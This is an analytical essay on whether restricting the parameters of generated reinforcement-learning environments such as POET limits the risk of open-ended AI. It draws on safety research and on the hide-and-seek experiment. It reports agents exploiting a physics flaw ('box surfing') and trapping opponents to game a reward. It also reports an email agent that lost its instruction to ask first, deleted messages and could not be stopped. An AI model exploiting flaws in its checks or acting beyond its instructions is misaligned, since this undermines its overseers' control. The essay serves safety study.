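# Whether restricting the parameters of training environments ever limited the risk of open-ended AI

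## Generated training environments and the claim that narrow ranges limit risk

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a simulated world and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. The environment is the simulated world, including its rules, its starting states and usually its reward. The policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. For a simulated two-legged walker, the environment is a strip of ground plus the physics that can make the walker fall. The reward could be the distance covered, and the policy is a neural network that turns joint angles and a reading of the ground ahead into motor commands.

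For most of the field's history, people designed training environments by hand. Clune and Stanley (2020) observed in *Enhanced POET* that once an agent has solved a fixed task, running the algorithm longer gains nothing. Some researchers therefore want the program to invent the problems as well as the solutions. An open-ended algorithm is a search process meant to keep producing new tasks and solutions without a final goal. Such algorithms are modeled on biological evolution, which Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) likened in *Open-endedness* to a single program that has run for billions of years without running out of inventions. For example, trees were a solution to the problem of survival, and tall trees then created a niche for giraffes.

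*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines open-endedness formally. An observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as environments or policies, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. The observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t is ℓ(t, T). The series is novel if, for any t and any later T, some still later T′ has a higher expected error: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if a longer history always lowers the expected error: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. The system is open-ended for that observer if the series is both novel and learnable. Television static is not open-ended, because an observer who has learned that it is uniform noise has nothing left to learn.

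Generated environments are appealing partly because nobody knows in advance which lessons lead to a hard skill. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, introduced an algorithm that evolves obstacle courses together with the walkers that cross them. It solved many courses that could not be solved by direct training from scratch or by a curriculum of gradually harder courses. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argued that competition between agents is no substitute for new worlds, because no amount of self-play at Go or virtual soccer, where the world around the players stays fixed, will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. Environment generators also supply training data, which Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, described as the new bottleneck in AI, in place of learning algorithms.

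The practice has since spread well beyond obstacle courses. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes pipelines in which one language-model agent builds a software environment, another writes its tests and a third states the problem. RepoFactory, the pipeline presented in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), turned real software projects into 10,159 coding environments. Training a Qwen language model on them raised its score on NL2Repo-Bench, a test of generating whole code repositories, by 22.6 percentage points. Coding agents also write worlds for simulated bodies to move in, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) gives SimWorld Studio as an example. Code is attractive because it runs the same way every time and a program can check the reward. However, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) notes that the method works only where somebody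 can specify the world as a program, and that a search engine, for example, is a poor candidate.

### Setting numbers and writing programs

A generator has to represent its environments in some format, called the environment encoding, which determines what the generator can change about them.

Suppose the task is to get a walker across a gap. In a restricted parameterization, the generator may vary only a few designer-chosen quantities within set ranges. One environment is then a short list, here with invented figures:

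- gap width: 1.5 (allowed: 0 to 3)
- stump height: 0.4 (allowed: 0 to 1)
- roughness of the ground: 2 (allowed: 0 to 5)

The generator can change a value in the list from 1.5 to 2.1, or flatten the stump. The interpreter, the fixed software that turns the list into a running world, determines everything else, including gravity, the walker's body, the reward for progress, and what a gap is. The course can never contain a door because the list has no entry for doors.

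Now let the generator write the environment as a program. In OMNI-EPIC, where a language model does the writing, the program contains four functions. For a gap spanned by a bridge with moving segments, they do roughly this:

- *reset* puts the agent at the start of the bridge and each segment in its initial position;
- *step* takes the agent's action, applies the physics and moves the segments;
- *reward* pays for progress across the bridge;
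- *terminated* ends the attempt when the agent falls off.

The generator can rewrite any of the four, including the reward. Faldor and colleagues illustrate what this adds with a ball and a moving target. In otherwise identical worlds, the task is shooting if the reward function rewards hitting the target, and steering the ball around the target if it penalises contact. A list of widths and heights cannot express that difference. OMNI-EPIC's programs still need an interpreter, since they run on an existing physics simulator, but far less of the task is fixed before the generator starts.

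### The claim

One could infer from this contrast that the older generators could not pose a dangerous task because they could only vary gaps and stumps. On this view, letting generators write programs removed that protection, because a program might pose such a task.

The premise is plausible, since no stump height amounts to a request for malware. But showing that narrow ranges limit risk requires a safety bound, not just a short list of tasks. Such a bound would limit the possible harm across every environment the generator can produce and every policy an agent can learn there.

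Two observations count against the claim that narrow parameter ranges limit risk. Agents in tightly bounded worlds have repeatedly learned behaviour that their designers did not plan, so limiting the task need not limit the policy an agent learns. Some worlds with fixed rules, such as Minecraft, also let a player build a working computer, so a world can hold tasks of any complexity even if its rules never change. A rival view relies instead on semantic control, which means accepting or rejecting tasks based on what they require and what they could cause, regardless of format.

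### Who has treated narrow ranges as a safeguard

The researchers who built the narrow generators described the narrowness as a defect. Clune, a co-author of POET, called it a "drawback" that the system was confined to one way of parameterizing one type of world, and noted that it therefore could not produce doors, tire swings, swimming, chess or mathematics. He proposed an encoding that could express any possible learning environment, which he named Darwin Complete. A year later, Clune and Stanley wrote that the original encoding was "limited and intrinsically capped". Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind also identified the environment parameterization as the key limitation on POET's open-endedness, since progress must stop once the agents can cross every possible terrain. Faldor and colleagues presented removing handcrafted parameters as an achievement of their system. They confined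 it to a single simulator, but as a first step towards a system that could install, modify or write its own simulators.

Clune suggested one restriction that might help, which was to keep all environments inside a physics simulator based on the laws of our own world. He wrote that an encoding that can express everything may be too large to search, and that the restriction would make the search more tractable. The skills learned would also be more likely to matter in reality and easier for people to comprehend. Being easier to comprehend could serve as a safety argument, but he did not use it as one.

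He also warned in the same essay that an algorithm designed to generate general AI could succeed suddenly, without its makers noticing in time, that its products would probably be harder to understand than a hand-built system, and that a simulated world of ruthless competition could breed violence and deception. He called for safety research specific to this approach and close contact with safety researchers. One of his remarks comes close to the claim about narrow ranges. He thought that no amount of computing power spent on recognizing images, playing Go or generating text would suddenly yield a sentient system, but that an AI-generating algorithm with the right ingredients might. That remark compares whole research programmes, not the range of a parameter such as gap width. Text generation has also since become the main route to general-purpose AI, which is a reason for caution about such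 judgments.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) traced the safety problem to the gap between what the designer wants and what the search produces. They separated three things that can differ. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including safety. The explicit incentives are the pressures the experimenter builds into the search. The agent incentives are the drives that emerge in agents that can learn. Their example treats evolution as if someone had started it to produce beneficial general intelligence, which would be the ideal objective. The explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, which does not specify intelligence. Human agent incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire, differ from both. They once served reproduction, but people now overeat and use birth control.

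In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive nearly matches what the experimenter wants. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which creative forces might eventually produce something good, and Ecoffet and colleagues expected this indirect link to make control harder. They compared the experimenter to the regulator of an economy or the designer of a large online game, who sets conditions and then watches what people do with them. They did not think the gap between explicit incentives and agents' own incentives was purely bad, since much of what people value in human life came from departing from the incentive set by evolution.

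A parameter range is one of the conditions the designer sets. It closes neither gap in this scheme, because an experimenter can reward the wrong thing as easily on a course with three adjustable numbers as on one written in Python. Ecoffet and colleagues mention encodings only as something to investigate, by testing how changes in a system's incentives or encoding affect what it discovers. They acknowledge having few confident recommendations of any kind.

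Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, comes closest to defending narrow worlds. He noted that simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics are nearly always closed and sparse, with, for example, a wheeled robot, some walls and perhaps a light switch. Negative side effects in such a world are "often impossible by definition", because the robot cannot damage itself or anything important. This is close to the claim that narrow ranges limit risk, and it holds while the simulation runs. But Lehman attributed the sparseness to convenience, since richer worlds take more modelling work and computation and are often irrelevant to the research question. He also drew nearly the opposite lesson, that researchers who want to deploy evolved agents among people may need to add fragile and valuable objects to their simulations so that the agents can learn not to break things.

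Hughes and colleagues imply a weaker version of this claim when they remark that leading open-ended systems operate in narrow, simulated environments, and that understanding the dangers becomes critical as training moves to broader simulations or the real world. This suggests that narrowness had kept the danger low, but they do not attribute that to restricted parameters rather than to the simulations' isolation from the outside world. No explicit defence of narrow ranges as a protection has turned up elsewhere, though one may exist. The claim that narrow ranges limit risk is best treated as an inference, easily drawn from the contrast between environments defined by numbers and those defined by programs, rather than as any particular author's position.

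### Open-ended risk without the question of format

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents, by which they mainly mean agents built on language models. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition and add a measure of harm, h. At time t, an observer with predictive model M_t can estimate the risk of a future artifact A as R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t] and accept the artifact if the estimate is below a threshold ε. Certification fails when one artifact passes and a later one exceeds the threshold, so a single check before deployment is not enough. The formula defines this failure but does not prove that it will occur, since novelty makes later artifacts harder to predict, not necessarily more harmful.

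Besides unpredictability, they list loss of control, values that drift as the system changes, results that nobody can trace or reproduce, wasted computation, and damage to society. They also propose a three-way trade-off in which gains in any two of safety, speed and novelty reduce the third, though they support it with examples rather than a derivation. In one of their cases, an agent built on the OpenClaw software was working through a real email inbox. When its working memory filled up, it compressed the contents and lost an earlier instruction to ask before acting. It then began deleting messages, and the user could not stop it remotely.

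The argument from novelty gives some support to the claim that narrow ranges limit risk, and critics of that claim should grant this. If a generator can only rearrange gaps and stumps, it will eventually stop producing anything new, and the part of the risk that comes from endless novelty will end. But this happens only once the system has stopped being open-ended, and it gives no assurance about the policies that agents learned before then.

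Sheth and colleagues propose confining exploration to behaviour close to what is already known to be safe, keeping consequential actions inside a sandbox, and setting budgets for how complex or novel each new artifact may be. They do not propose restricting the parameter ranges of training environments. The budgets come closest to that, but their purpose is to keep the artifacts simple enough, and the changes slow enough, for people to keep evaluating them.

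## What a range of parameters can and cannot guarantee

POET is a good test of whether narrow ranges limit risk, because its whole environment encoding fits in a few lines. Wang and colleagues built it on Bipedal Walker, a standard test problem in which a two-legged robot crosses a two-dimensional landscape from left to right. The controller, a small neural network, takes in 24 readings at each moment, ten from laser rangefinders that sense the terrain and the rest from the robot's body. It outputs four commands to the motors that drive the robot's hips and knees.

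### How POET makes courses and walkers

The encoding covers five properties of a course:

- stump height, up to 5
- gap width, up to 10
- step height, up to 5
- number of steps in a staircase, up to 9
- roughness of the ground, up to 10

For stumps, gaps and step heights, the encoding stores a minimum and a maximum, and the interpreter picks each obstacle's size at random between them. Eight numbers define a course, along with a random seed that makes the draws repeatable. The designers fixed the rest. At each time step the robot gains 130 times the distance it has moved forward, minus small penalties for tilting its hull and for motor effort, and it loses 100 if it falls. An attempt ends when the robot falls or reaches the end of the course, or after 2,000 time steps. Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved if the robot reached the far end with a score of at least 230.

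POET keeps a list of courses, each with its own controller. The list starts with flat ground and a controller with random weights. When a controller scores at least 200, POET may copy its course and change some or all of the copy's numbers. Each moves up or down by a set amount, 0.2 for the heights and 0.4 for gap width, but never past the maximum. Roughness moves by a random amount of up to 0.6. One round can yield 512 altered copies.

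Most of these would waste training time, so POET runs the parent's controller on each new course and discards those where it scores below 50 (too hard to learn from) or above 300 (too easy). Among the courses that pass, it favours those whose numbers differ most from the five most similar courses so far. In the main runs, POET kept a list of 20 active courses and dropped the oldest to make room for new ones. The test doesn't screen for safety, because it checks only the size of the score and not how the robot earned it.

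Training uses evolution strategies, a method that needs only the final score of each attempt. POET makes 512 slightly altered copies of a controller's weights, runs each copy on the course, and shifts the weights towards the copies that did well. Leaving out some refinements, weights w become

w + α · (1/nσ) · Σ E(w + σεᵢ) · εᵢ

where n is 512, εᵢ is a random change to the weights, σ is the size of the changes, E is the score and α sets how far the weights move.

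Finally, POET regularly tries every controller on every other course, both as it is and after one training step there. If a controller from another course beats the current one, POET replaces the current one with a copy of it. Each of the three main runs made about 19,000 replacement attempts, and roughly half succeeded. In one case, a robot on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on bent knees. A copy of it went to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where further training brought its score to 349. The kneeling walker, with the same amount of training and no transfer, reached 309.

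### The same ranges, different skills

Wang and colleagues tested whether POET was needed to solve the courses it generated. They ran evolution strategies directly on courses that POET had solved, starting from random weights. They made five attempts per course, with up to 16,000 training steps each. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, all far below the 230 that POET had exceeded. The robots had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop, which avoided the penalty for falling.

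The second comparison was a hand-made curriculum. The robot started on flat ground, and each new course moved some of the obstacle settings one step towards the target. The robot advanced when it scored 200, the same threshold POET uses before copying a course. Each attempt had as much computation as POET had spent on the target and all its ancestors. A course's difficulty level depended on how many of three conditions it met: stumps reaching at least 2.4, gaps reaching at least 6, and roughness of at least 4.5. Courses that met one were "challenging", those that met two were "very challenging" and those that met all three were "extremely challenging". The curriculum could often solve the challenging courses but fell well short on the other two levels. Wang and colleagues also ran POET with only transfer switched off, and it solved no extremely challenging courses.

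These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because the targets were courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues accept that some analysis after the fact is hard to avoid with an algorithm that has no target of its own. Clune and Stanley later got the same pattern with a richer encoding and a second training method. This selection of targets matters little for safety, because the ranges do not determine what an agent can learn. The training method and the permitted obstacle sizes were the same throughout, but what the robots learned depended on the order in which they met the courses and on which controllers moved between them.

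### What a safety bound would have to say

Let P be the set of parameter settings that the ranges allow, and let I(p) be the environment that the interpreter builds from a setting p. Let Π be the set of policies that an agent could learn in the system. Running a policy π in I(p) produces a trajectory τ, the full record of states and actions from start to finish, and h(τ) is the harm that results. The system has a safety bound at threshold ε if

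for every p in P and every π in Π: E[h(τ) | I(p), π] ≤ ε.

Sheth and colleagues put a threshold on one artifact at a time, using an observer's estimate at that moment. This bound is stricter, since it has to cover courses and walkers that do not exist yet. But a rare disaster can have little effect on expected harm. A one-in-a-million chance of harm 1,000 adds only 0.001. Someone worried about disasters would instead want a still stricter bound, which keeps the probability of harm above ε below some tiny δ.

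*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by three components: a world model that describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification that states what must not happen, and a verifier that produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification. The guarantee covers all inputs, but only relative to the world model. A parameter range defines which inputs the guarantee has to cover, and is not itself one of the three components. Narrowing the range makes verification easier, but somebody still has to supply the specification and the proof.

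Most of the difficulty is in working out Π. POET's walkers learned to cross the widest gaps, but an agent trained directly on those gaps stopped at the edge in all five attempts. An evaluator who relied on direct training to find out which policies were learnable might wrongly conclude that no walker in this system would ever cross them. Π also cannot be worked out one course at a time, because policies transfer between courses, and the policy on a flat course may have learned its skills on a stumpy one. If harm can occur during training, Π must include every altered copy that the search tries, not just the controllers it keeps. Ecoffet and colleagues list finding good solutions without ever evaluating a catastrophic one as an open problem for open-ended search. They suggest a simple benchmark in which the search must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing a policy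 that hits a wall.

### Four conditions

A proof of the bound would need four conditions to hold.

The system has to enforce the ranges. This is nearly trivial in POET, where the mutation step cannot raise a parameter past its maximum. But even here, defining P takes some care. Wang and colleagues list maximum values of 5 for stumps and 10 for gaps, yet the "maxed out" course they use for measuring distances has stumps of 3 and gaps of 8. The difference did not harm their experiment, but a proof would have to choose one set of numbers and show that the software stays within it, including when something smarter than random mutation picks the settings.

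For a proof to hold, the interpreter has to behave as its designers believe. The proof is based on the physics as people understand it, while the agent trains against the physics as the code runs it. Agents have exploited such differences before, including flaws in the physics engine of a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The problem grows when the interpreter is itself a neural network trained to predict what happens next. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works on such systems and concludes that accurate prediction alone does not establish safety, because an error in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to an unsafe decision and persist through later updates. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable models of how an AI system affects its environment as a research goal, and describes them as still challenging to construct.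 A physics simulator is an easier case because engineers can inspect the code that defines its entire world, but that advantage disappears once the harm in question could happen outside the code.

The bound also has to cover harm over whole trajectories. If every time step may do at most 0.001 units of harm, an attempt of 2,000 steps may do 2 units, so a per-step limit has to be ε divided by the number of steps. Even that limit fails when steps are harmful only in combination. Briefly opening a gas valve is harmless, and so is striking a match, but striking a match just after opening the valve is dangerous. The reward can't replace h either. POET's reward depends on forward movement, posture and motor effort, so a walker that damaged everything it stepped on would score as well as a careful one.

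Finally, the bound holds only if the effects stay inside the simulator. If they do, harm to the outside world is zero by definition for every environment the simulator can run, including those that a generator writes as programs, so the proof doesn't depend on the parameter ranges. (The simulated agents themselves might still be harmed if they could ever suffer, a possibility that Clune takes seriously.) If effects can leave, for example through a trained controller that somebody installs in a machine, the ranges don't limit what happens next.

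Ranges can still help with containment. When a generator outputs Python, engineers need a sandbox because the code could access the network or delete files. A generator that outputs eight numbers poses neither risk unless the interpreter has a serious bug. This is a good reason to prefer the numbers, although it concerns computer security and not what agents learn.

### A hundred thousand courses

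A narrow range of parameters can be small enough to test completely. Suppose an encoding has five parameters with ten levels each, so it can describe 10⁵ = 100,000 courses. If each course is fully deterministic and takes one second to run, a tester can run a finished policy on every course in about 28 hours on a single processor and know exactly what it does on all of them, without sampling or extrapolation. Nobody can do this with an encoding that accepts any program, so advocates of narrow ranges have a solid argument here.

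POET's encoding allows too many courses to test them all, so a tester would have to sample. Stump heights, gap widths and step heights move in fixed increments, which gives 26 possible values for each end of an interval. Three such intervals allow about 43 million combinations, before counting the number of steps, the roughness or the random seed. If 3,000 randomly chosen courses produce no harm, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of courses are harmful. Among 100,000 courses, nearly a hundred could still be harmful, whereas the bound requires that there be none.

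The larger problem is that the bound covers every policy the agent could learn, not just one finished policy. If the agent chooses among six actions at each of 240 steps, it has 6²⁴⁰ possible action sequences on a single course, or about 6 × 10¹⁸⁶. That agent is simpler than POET's walker, which sets four motors to any value in a continuous range at each of up to 2,000 steps. Even if each motor could only be on or off, the walker would have 16²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸. Cutting the number of courses from 100,000 to one would barely change these figures, because almost all of the possibilities come from the agent's choice of actions.

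Most of the 6²⁴⁰ sequences are aimless twitching that no training process would produce, and a large number of possible behaviours does not mean that any of them is dangerous. A safety proof can also cover all the sequences without listing them. Chess has far too many possible games to list, yet anyone can prove that a bishop which starts on a white square will never stand on a black one, because every move keeps it on the same colour. Similarly, a proof might show that a process cannot open a network connection whichever sequence it runs, but it would rely on a property of the interpreter and the machine it runs on, not on the width of the gaps.

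Instead of covering Π, a tester could check policies as they appear. POET trains 20 controllers over as many as 25,200 iterations, so a full run passes through about half a million versions. Checking each of them on all 100,000 courses in the example, at a second per course, would take about six years on 256 processors, while training took ten days on the same number. Checking only the controllers that somebody plans to use would be more sensible, and a narrow encoding makes that feasible, though each result holds only until the next training step changes the weights.

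### The case for narrow ranges

The main argument that narrow ranges offer protection is that agents cannot learn certain skills in a limited world. It draws on Clune's point that competition between agents is no substitute for new worlds, which he made in favour of richer environments. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. This produced superhuman Go players and strong teams at Dota, an online battle game, but the non-living part of the world never changes. A Go board has 361 points, and none of them represents a road or rewards good steering. Clune concluded that such agents will never learn to drive or do science, however long they play, and he thought the same limit applied to systems that generate new reward functions inside one fixed world. More computing power does not help, because the world lacks what agents would need to learn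 these skills.

The argument is stronger for POET. Its controller starts from random weights, so everything it learns comes from the simulator. It has about 2,700 connections, far too few to store much knowledge. It senses only terrain and its own joints, and it can only bend its legs. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that difficulty would eventually "max out" at the largest gaps and stumps, and that the robot's fixed body limits what it can jump over. Nobody has described a plausible way for such a system to cause serious harm, and it is clearly safe.

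It is less clear which of POET's features make it safe, but changing them one at a time suggests that the size of its network, its random starting weights and its isolation matter much more than the limits on its obstacles. If the maximum gap width rises from 10 to 10,000, the robot falls into wider holes, but nobody is in more danger. If the ranges stay the same and a large pretrained model replaces the small network, the agent no longer gets all its knowledge from the simulator, so the argument about missing lessons no longer applies. If the four motor commands go to a heavy machine in a room with people, also with the original ranges, the walker can injure someone.

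Clune's argument is also narrower than it first seems, because it is a judgment about particular worlds, not a theorem. It is convincing for Go because Go has so little content. But a world can have both fixed rules and rich content, as Clune himself noticed. He suggested that one training environment might contain an entire curriculum, and asked whether a human lifetime on Earth counts as many learning environments or as a single complex one. As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics did not change while evolution was producing animals that drive and do science. A fixed world should therefore be judged by how much there is to learn in it, which the number of adjustable parameters does not measure.

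The argument is also about how broad an AI's skills are. It gives good reason to think that a Go program will not become a general intelligence, but no reason to think that a narrow skill is harmless, and many harmful skills are narrow.

### Tasks, behaviour, ability and consequences

Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify what they claim to be limiting. They could mean at least four things: the tasks a generator can produce, how an agent behaves on those tasks, what the agent has become able to do, and the consequences in the world.

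A range of parameters does limit which tasks a generator can produce. POET, for example, cannot produce a task with a door in it, because it has no parameter for doors. The limit is a little looser than the list of parameters suggests, since obstacles combine, and a stump just before a wide gap is a different problem from either one alone. Still, a well-chosen encoding can guarantee that a generator will never produce a certain kind of task.

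The parameter ranges guarantee very little about how an agent behaves on a given course. On POET's courses, some walkers knelt, others stood up and jumped, and others stopped at the first obstacle and waited for time to run out. All three earned their scores under the same rules. The physics and the robot's body, which has four motors, limit what it can do, and the reward determines which of the possible behaviours training favours. A designer who wants to rule out a behaviour will usually have to change the body, the physics or the reward.

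An agent's abilities are harder to observe than its behaviour. When POET moved the upright walker back to flat ground, the walker had just learned to jump over stumps. A tester watching it on the flat course would have seen it walk well but could not have known that it could jump. Since abilities come from an agent's whole training history, they may be hard to predict from the initial settings. To measure how predictable the results are, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running an open-ended search for a while, splitting it into several copies with different random seeds, and seeing how far the copies diverge. If they all end up with similar agents, the initial conditions, including the parameter ranges, predict more than sceptics allow. Ecoffet and colleagues leave both possibilities open, noting that open-ended systems are complex enough for small changes to have large effects, but that they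 may also settle into regular, predictable patterns.

The consequences of open-ended search depend on where its products are used. Ecoffet and colleagues expected many of the near-term risks to come from moving agents out of simulation. Running the search in the real world is too expensive, so researchers train agents in a simulator and then transfer them to a reality that differs from it. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed POET as a test case, in which researchers could change some of the physical constants, or rebuild the obstacle courses in a more realistic physics engine, and see how the walkers coped. Hughes and colleagues add that the danger grows when an open-ended system acts directly on its surroundings instead of giving its results to people.

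*POET* (Wang et al., 2019) proposes using its algorithm to generate test roads for self-driving cars and, more speculatively, to invent new proteins and chemical processes. Like one of POET's obstacle courses, a protein can be described by a list of settings with a strict range, since each position holds one of twenty standard amino acids. This range is narrow, but it still includes the poison ricin. A simulator that scored such lists would do no damage by itself, but a laboratory could make the molecule from the list.

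## Unplanned behaviour inside fixed limits

Nobody can list every policy that agents might learn in a training system, but researchers can watch what agents learn in a small world and compare it with what they expected. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gives an unusually full record of a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. It describes the rules, the stages of learning and the points at which the agents surprised the researchers.

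### Hide-and-seek in an 18-metre square

Each game takes place in a physics simulator, on flat ground inside an 18-metre square. A program sets up the game by drawing from fixed ranges:

- one to three hiders, and one to three seekers
- three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated
- two movable ramps
- walls and rooms that nobody can move, in a random layout

The starting positions are also random. This parameterization is restricted, and it is more static than POET's because the program keeps drawing from the same ranges however well the agents play.

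The agents are spheres with three kinds of action. An agent can move or turn, grab an object close in front of it, and lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. It receives the position and speed of anything within a 135-degree cone in front of it, unless something blocks the view, and 30 range sensors measure distances all around it.

A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders gain 1 point per step while all of them are out of sight and lose 1 while a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite score. An agent that goes too far outside the square loses 10 points. Moving boxes or ramps earns no reward in itself, so it benefits an agent only if it helps the agent hide or seek.

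As the teams trained against each other, their strategies went through six phases:

1. At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers were moving ramps up to the forts and jumping in.
4. Within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before building.
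5. After about 380 million games in all, the seekers began "box surfing". A seeker brought a box to one of the locked ramps, used the ramp to climb on top of the box, and rode it to the fort.
6. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes before building their shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019) dates this to 458 million games.

According to Quanta Magazine, the first four phases did not surprise the researchers. They had expected the fourth to be the last, because the hiders had apparently taken away the seekers' only tool. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the agents had found strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

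Surfing is possible because the simulator's push action applies a force to the agent whether or not it is touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grips it can therefore move itself and the box together. A person standing on a crate cannot do this because they have nothing to push against.

When the seekers began to surf, every setting, including the number of boxes, the ramps and the walls, was still within the range the designers had specified. The designers had wrongly believed that the interpreter would keep seekers out of a fort once the ramps were locked. Of the four things a limit might apply to, the generated tasks stayed within bounds, and there were no consequences outside the simulator. The other two, the agents' behaviour and their capabilities, went beyond what the designers thought the world allowed.

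About 270 million games passed between the fourth phase and the fifth without a new strategy. A tester who examined the agents at any point in that stretch would have found play settled into four known strategies, and could reasonably have reported that the game was fully understood.

### Tasks that agents set one another

The seekers learned to surf because the hiders had locked the ramps, which nobody had programmed them to do. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used the name autocurriculum for a sequence of new challenges that agents create by adapting to each other. They illustrate it with a solitary version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left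 to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, gives the game enough depth to occupy people for millennia on the same board.

A little notation shows where the new tasks come from. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when a seeker takes action a and a hider takes action b. The designers' parameters and the physics engine determine T. Suppose there is one player on each side and the hider can see everything. If the hider follows policy π_H, the world that the seeker has to deal with is

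T_seeker(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_H(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

When the hider learns to lock the ramps, T stays the same but T_seeker changes. Dragging a ramp to the fort used to work and now fails, as if a designer had rewritten the game with the ramps fixed at the edge. In the terms of the safety bound, a seeker's task depends on both a setting p from P and an opponent's policy from Π, and the parameter ranges limit only p.

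This could mean that the agents faced new tasks or only that they found new strategies for an old one. Both are correct, depending on whether the environment includes the opponents. If it includes only the ground, the objects, the rules and the reward, the task was always hide-and-seek, and surfing was a new strategy for it. A defender of narrow ranges can then fairly say that the generator never produced a task its designers had not allowed. But for a seeker trying to improve, the hiders are part of the environment, and each of their discoveries creates a problem that no designer wrote down. POET's walkers cross their courses alone, so limiting what the generator can produce also limits the problems a walker has to solve. When several agents are learning, they also create problems for one another, which limits on the generator do not rule out.

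An autocurriculum does not produce unlimited novelty, however. Leibo and colleagues point out that in a game like rock-paper-scissors, the players' best responses can form a cycle, so the same challenges return forever. Baker and colleagues call the strategy space of their game "inherently bounded" and doubt that play would go beyond the six phases. Every problem the teams set each other consisted of boxes, ramps and walls. This fits Clune's view that self-play in a fixed world will not teach an agent to drive.

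Baker and colleagues also tested the agents outside the games they had trained on. Training had never included more than three hiders or two ramps, but the hiders' score fell only gradually with four to six hiders, or with three or four ramps. The agents' abilities therefore extended beyond the training ranges. But in five tests of memory, navigation and construction, agents that had first trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than two comparison groups on only three. In one of the other two tests, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch and ended up no better, despite hundreds of millions of games of practice at building forts. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with the original game to be easy to reuse.

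### What happened when the games varied less

The same experiment also provides some of the better evidence for narrow ranges. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents several times, with less random variation between games each time. When they removed the walls and rooms, the agents reached four phases instead of six. When they also reduced the teams to one player each, the agents reached only two, in which the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. The agents still reached two phases when the number and shape of the boxes were fixed, and then the starting positions as well. So a narrower range went with fewer strategies, and surfing never appeared in the versions without walls.

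However, counting parameters would not have predicted this result, because most of the ranges could shrink to a single value without changing how many phases appeared. The agents still reached all six with one player per side and exactly seven boxes of fixed shape, as long as the walls and rooms stayed random.

A second, much simpler arena gave a similar result. It had two boxes, one ramp and one room in a corner. The room's walls never moved, but its one or two doors changed position. The agents still went through four phases, as many as in the version without walls, which had up to nine boxes. They could not lock ramps in this arena, so the hiders instead pulled the ramp into the room before blocking the doors. The two arenas differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a room with doors seems to have given the agents more to discover than extra variation in the boxes did.

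Baker and colleagues attribute the effect to exploration. Only a specific series of actions with a ramp or a box raises the score, and varied games make agents more likely to find it by chance. If so, a narrow range delays a discovery without making it impossible, since reducing the variation did not change the movement rule that surfing relies on. Training scale had a similar effect. The network normally learned from batches of 64,000 short stretches of play. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, the agents never reached even the fourth phase in the time allowed, although the game was identical. When a run stops early, the training budget may therefore be the cause more than the world is, and someone with a larger budget might get further with the same ranges.

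### Which assumption failed

Surfing is one of many such stories. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built them, 16 of them newly documented. It is a sequel to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a similar collection from research on evolutionary algorithms, which suggested that such surprises may be a universal property of complex evolving systems. Clune and Lehman worked on both papers. They and their colleagues gathered the new stories partly through a public call for surprising behaviour, which would not attract reports of agents that behaved as expected. The collection is therefore good evidence that such surprises happen, but it can't show how often.

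In some cases the designers misjudged what behaviour the reward would encourage. Baker and colleagues tried a variant of their game in which 50 pieces of food lay in the middle of an empty, walled area. The seekers earned 3 points for each piece they ate, and the hiders lost 3. The hiders had seven long boxes and 100 time steps to prepare while the seekers could not move. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner, and the third followed at a distance and then quickly closed the gap with a box. Trapping the seekers was an efficient way to keep the food from being eaten, which the reward encouraged, and it did not depend on a flaw in the physics.

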